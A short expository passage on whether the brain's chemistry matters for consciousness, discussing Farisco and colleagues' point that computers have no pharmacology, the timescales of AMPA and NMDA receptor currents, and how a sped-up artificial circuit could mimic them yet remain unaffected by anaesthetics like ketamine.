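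Farisco and colleagues describe the brain's speed as a consequence of its organisation and do not treat slowness as an ingredient of consciousness. They are more interested in the brain's chemical variety. They point out that computers have "no pharmacology", whereas drugs that act on receptors can alter or abolish human consciousness. One of their examples is the hypothesis that fast AMPA receptors for glutamate may help sensory areas respond quickly, while slow NMDA receptors, which also respond to glutamate, may help the front of the brain retain what has been perceived.

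Currents through AMPA receptors typically fade within a few milliseconds, while those through NMDA receptors last on the order of 100 milliseconds. An accelerated circuit could imitate the pair with synapses whose currents lasted 3 and 100 microseconds, and keep the ratio that the hypothesis relies on. But it would have no receptors for an anaesthetic to act on, whatever its speed. An engineer could perhaps reproduce some of the effects of ketamine, which blocks NMDA receptors, by weakening the slow synapses, but the drug itself would not affect the circuit.
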